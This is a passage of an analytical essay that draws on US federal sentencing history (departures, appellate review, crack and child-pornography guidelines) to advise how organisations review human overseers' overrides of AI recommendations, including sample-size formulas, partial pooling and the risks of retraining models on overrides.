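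Reviewers also need to check some of the inputs against the original documents. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity* describes "hidden departures", in which lawyers avoid a guideline by bargaining over charges or facts. A judge must explain an open departure, and an appeal court can review it, but a hidden one may leave no record. In a mid-1990s survey of federal probation offices, 43 percent of districts reported that the facts behind the guideline calculations in plea agreements were accurate and complete half the time or less.

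### How much to defer

A reviewer who is measuring accuracy shouldn't defer to the overseer at all, because asking only whether a decision was tolerable hides most mistakes. How much to defer is harder to decide when the reviewer can reverse the decision.

The Supreme Court's reasons for deferring to trial judges apply to an overseer who learned something that the file can't convey, such as how confused a patient seemed. They hardly apply if the overseer and the reviewer saw the same information on a screen. Reversing a decision helps only if the reviewer's judgment is better than the overseer's. If both are right in 60 percent of disputed cases, letting the reviewer decide all of those cases leaves accuracy at 60 percent and doubles the work.

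Strict review, however, seems to make overseers depart at more similar rates. The U.S. Sentencing Commission compared how often judges within each of the 94 federal districts sentenced below the guideline range without the prosecution's backing. In 64 districts, judges' rates were closest together under the PROTECT Act and furthest apart after *Gall*. The Commission judged this by looking at charts. The Act had also restricted the grounds for departing, so strict review may not be the only cause. The average size of the reductions varied widely in every period, and changes in the law didn't seem to affect it.

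The Commission asked Congress to strengthen appellate review, including by requiring every appeals court to presume that a within-range sentence is reasonable. Moore (2012), in *Statement of Raymond Moore*, opposed this on behalf of the federal defenders and told the Commission to fix guidelines that were too severe before treating judges' discretion as a problem. The two sides disagreed about whether the guidelines or the judges were at fault, and no standard of review can settle that.

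An organisation with a new AI system usually doesn't yet know whether the system or its overseers are more reliable. Its reviewers could begin by reversing only overrides that are clearly mistaken, while using a blind sample to measure how overrides turn out. If the sample shows that one kind of override usually fails, reviewers can stop deferring to overseers on that kind.

### Whether larger departures need stronger reasons

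The U.S. Sentencing Commission also wanted Congress to write into law the principle from *Gall* that a larger departure needs a stronger justification. The argument is that a wrong departure of 40 months does more damage than a wrong departure of four months. But following a recommendation that is 40 months off does just as much damage, and a rule that demands justification only for departures doesn't account for that.

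A very large gap between the overseer's view and the system's recommendation often means that one of them has made a gross mistake, such as misplacing a decimal point or using another patient's scan. Such a gap is a good reason to check the facts before the decision takes effect, which is more useful than asking for a longer explanation. The earlier error model misses this because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, overseers should move the same fraction of the way towards their own view whether the gap is 5 months or 50, so a large gap is no more suspect than a small one.

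The harm an override would do if it were wrong is a better guide for reviewers than its distance from the AI's recommendation. Doubling the dose of a harmless vitamin is a large departure with little risk, while a much smaller increase in a blood thinner can be dangerous. Fixed thresholds also invite evasion, because many overseers will choose a 19 percent change if anything above 20 percent requires them to write a full page.

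### When the overseer thinks the model is wrong about a kind of case

Some overseers override a model because they think it misjudges every case of a certain kind. Justice Ginsburg's reasoning in *Kimbrough* suggests sending such objections to the model's owner, who can study far more cases than any overseer. The U.S. Sentencing Commission similarly asked for closer review of judges who vary from a guideline on policy grounds, warning that they were substituting their own views for the collective judgment of Congress and the Commission.

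The main objection is delay. A patient can't wait six months for a vendor to answer, and an owner who isn't required to answer may never do so. If overseers can't object openly, some will instead cite the facts of the case as their reason for departing, and the owner won't learn of their objections.

Overseers can also coordinate without the owner. Baron-Evans and Stith describe how federal judges began citing each other's analyses of unsound guidelines after *Booker*. A judge in southern Ohio, for example, adopted a northern Iowa court's reasoning and treated crack and powder cocaine equally. This practice spreads good arguments, but a defendant whose judge is not persuaded gets no benefit.

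A workable compromise would let overseers override the model's recommendation in the case before them and mark their reason as an objection to the model. The reviewer would collect these objections from across the organisation. If 40 overseers each make five such objections a year, the reviewer has 200, enough for a reasonable test. If most of the objections prove right, the reviewer could issue a temporary correction for everyone to follow and give the model's owner a deadline to fix the model or explain why it is sound.

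### What the numbers can show about one overseer

It takes far longer to judge a single overseer. In a yes-or-no decision, someone whose overrides are right half the time adds nothing, so the question is whether the true success rate differs from 50 percent. The number of overrides with known outcomes needed to find out is approximately:

overrides needed = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

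Here p is the overseer's true success rate. The 1.96 gives at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that an overseer with a 50 percent rate is better or worse than that. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

| True success rate | Overrides needed | Cases needed if the overseer overrides 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 7,830 |
| 60% | 194 | 1,940 |
| 70% | 47 | 470 |

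A federal judge with 117 cases a year, the average at the time of *Gall*, would need more than 16 years to reach 1,940. The model, the caseload and the judge would all have changed by then. The figures also hold only if every override has a known outcome. In bail, no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so an office would have to compare failure rates at the same release rate instead.

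The formula also applies to bad overseers. About 47 overrides are enough to identify someone who is right only 30 percent of the time, so a yearly check can reveal serious problems even though it can't rank ordinary performers. Ranking is risky in any case, because if an office tests 100 overseers who all have a true rate of 50 percent, about five will seem to differ from that rate by luck.

Partial pooling makes better use of short records by pulling each overseer's score towards the group average. Suppose the average success rate for overrides in an office is 55 percent, and overseers' true rates typically differ from that by 5 points. The group average should get the same weight as 98 overrides. An overseer who was right in 15 of 20 overrides has a raw score of 75 percent, but the best estimate of their true rate is (0.55 × 98 + 15) / (98 + 20), or about 58 percent.

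### Rare decisions with high stakes

Some decisions, such as removing a child from home or shutting down part of a power grid, are too rare for one organisation's records to show whether overrides help. Reviewers could pool records across organisations. If twenty hospitals each make ten overrides of one kind a year, the pooled records will include 200 a year, which can show whether such overrides generally help, though not whether a particular doctor's do.

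An expert panel can also examine past decisions one by one. It should read each case file as it stood at the time and judge the decision before learning what happened, since a bad outcome can make a sensible decision look careless.

Unlike the other two methods, a blind second opinion can help the person whose case is still open. Suppose a doctor's overrides are right 60 percent of the time, and a colleague who reads the file without seeing the AI's answer or the doctor's is right 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the colleague's agreement raises the chance that the override is right to 78 percent, and disagreement lowers it to 39 percent. If the colleague knows the doctor's decision and defers to it half the time, agreement raises the chance only to 66 percent. Colleagues with the same training will share some mistakes, so even a blind opinion is a little less informative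 than these figures suggest.

### Whether written reasons help

Written reasons for a departure give a reviewer something to check, but writing them may not improve the overseer's decision. Lerner and Tetlock's review of experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that having to justify a judgment encourages careful, self-critical thinking only when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves mostly look for arguments in their own defence, and those who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it.

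Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that holding people accountable for how they decided improved their judgments in some respects, while holding them accountable only for outcomes made their judgments worse. Overseers who fear blame for a single unlucky result may also make worse judgments.

A longer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People held accountable for their accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, though accountability for reasoning did more to help people share useful knowledge. The forecasters answered many questions and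 had months to learn from the results, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier study.

Reviewers should hold overseers accountable for their reasoning in individual cases, but for outcomes only across many cases. To give a useful reason, an overseer names a fact, cites where it appears in the file and explains why the recommendation missed it. An overseer can write "Four years in juvenile custody, page 12, not counted in the score" in seconds, and a reviewer can check it. The overseer should write the reason before the decision becomes final, without knowing who will read it. A fluent page that a language model drafted afterwards is poor evidence of what the overseer was thinking.

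Asking overseers for a sentence of explanation in a random 5 percent of all cases, including those where they accepted the recommendation, would also make them less tempted to agree just to avoid writing reasons.

### What the Sentencing Commission learned from judges

Stephen Breyer, one of the first commissioners and later a Supreme Court justice, described in a 1993 opinion how departures were supposed to improve the guidelines. Judges would explain why they departed, and the appeals courts and the Commission would "examine, and learn from, those reasons". Baron-Evans and Stith blame the Commission for the breakdown of this process under the binding guidelines. It restricted the permitted grounds for departure so tightly that the records contained few of the objections it most needed.

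Poor record-keeping did further damage. For years the Commission's published figures combined departures that prosecutors had requested, other than rewards for cooperation, with those that judges made on their own. The combined category made up 18.1 percent of sentences in 2001. Removing the prosecutors' share lowered the figure to 10.9 percent, but the Commission did this only after Congress had passed the PROTECT Act to restrict judges' departures. An AI override log should record who asked for each override, since one requested by a manager or customer is weak evidence of the overseer's judgment.

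Crack cocaine sentencing is the best-known case where departures helped change a rule. After *Booker*, the share of crack sentences below the range rose from 4.3 to 14.7 percent. In 2007 the Commission cut the crack ranges by two offence levels, citing disagreement in the courts among its reasons. Departures became even more common after *Kimbrough*, and in 2010 Congress reduced the ratio between powder and crack from 100-to-1 to 18-to-1. Baron-Evans and Stith give *Booker* much of the credit. But the Commission had opposed the ratio since 1995, so the judges mainly added pressure. The Commission did seem to learn from departures in a smaller reform in 2010, when it dropped the extra criminal history points for people who offended soon after leaving prison and noted that judges had often gone below the range in those cases.

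The sentencing guideline for child pornography offences shows how departures can persist without a remedy. In 2025, judges sentenced within the range in 38 percent of these cases and gave downward variances in 54 percent, with an average reduction of 37 percent, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Child Pornography Offenses*. The within-range share was much the same in 2019, at 39.6 percent. One reason is that the guideline raises the sentence according to the number of images, with the maximum increase applying above 600. A typical possession case involved 2,350 images by 2019, according to Criminal Legal News' *USSC Report Highlights Problems with Sentencing in Child Porn Cases*. Almost everyone therefore received the full increase, and it no longer separated worse cases from less serious ones.

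Judges have been reporting the same fault to the Commission for years, but the Commission can't easily fix it because Congress itself put that increase into the guideline in 2003. Before an organisation invites objections to an AI system, it should make sure that someone has the power to change the system and a duty to respond.

### Retraining a model on overrides

A model's owner can likewise use overrides, first to find missing information. In Houston, for example, Manchanda and colleagues traced puzzling bail decisions to errors and gaps in the database. An owner who repeatedly saw such reasons for overrides would know which field to add or repair. The model might then need fewer overrides without copying anyone's judgment.

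Treating each override as the right answer and training the model to reproduce it is quicker but riskier. Suppose people with and without a telephone are equally likely to miss court, but judges detain 30 percent of those without one and 10 percent of the others. A model trained on these decisions will learn to treat having no telephone as a reason to detain. Next year it recommends detention for more of those people, the judges agree and the override rate falls. The model's owner may take the lower rate as proof of progress, although the model has spread some judges' mistake to every courtroom that uses it.

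Training on outcomes avoids copying the judges but is subject to the selective labels problem. Retraining on cases from the blind sample is safer, if they are weighted so that overrides don't count for more than their real share. The owner should then test the old and new versions on other cases from that sample and compare their error rates, both overall and for different groups of people.

The model's influence also contaminates the data over time. When an overseer accepts a wrong recommendation, the record seems to confirm it, and the next version of the model is trained on that record. To prevent this, an organisation can have overseers decide a small random share of cases before they see any recommendation. Those decisions will still reflect the overseers' biases, but not the model's. If they increasingly differ from decisions made with the model's advice, that would be an early sign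 of trouble.
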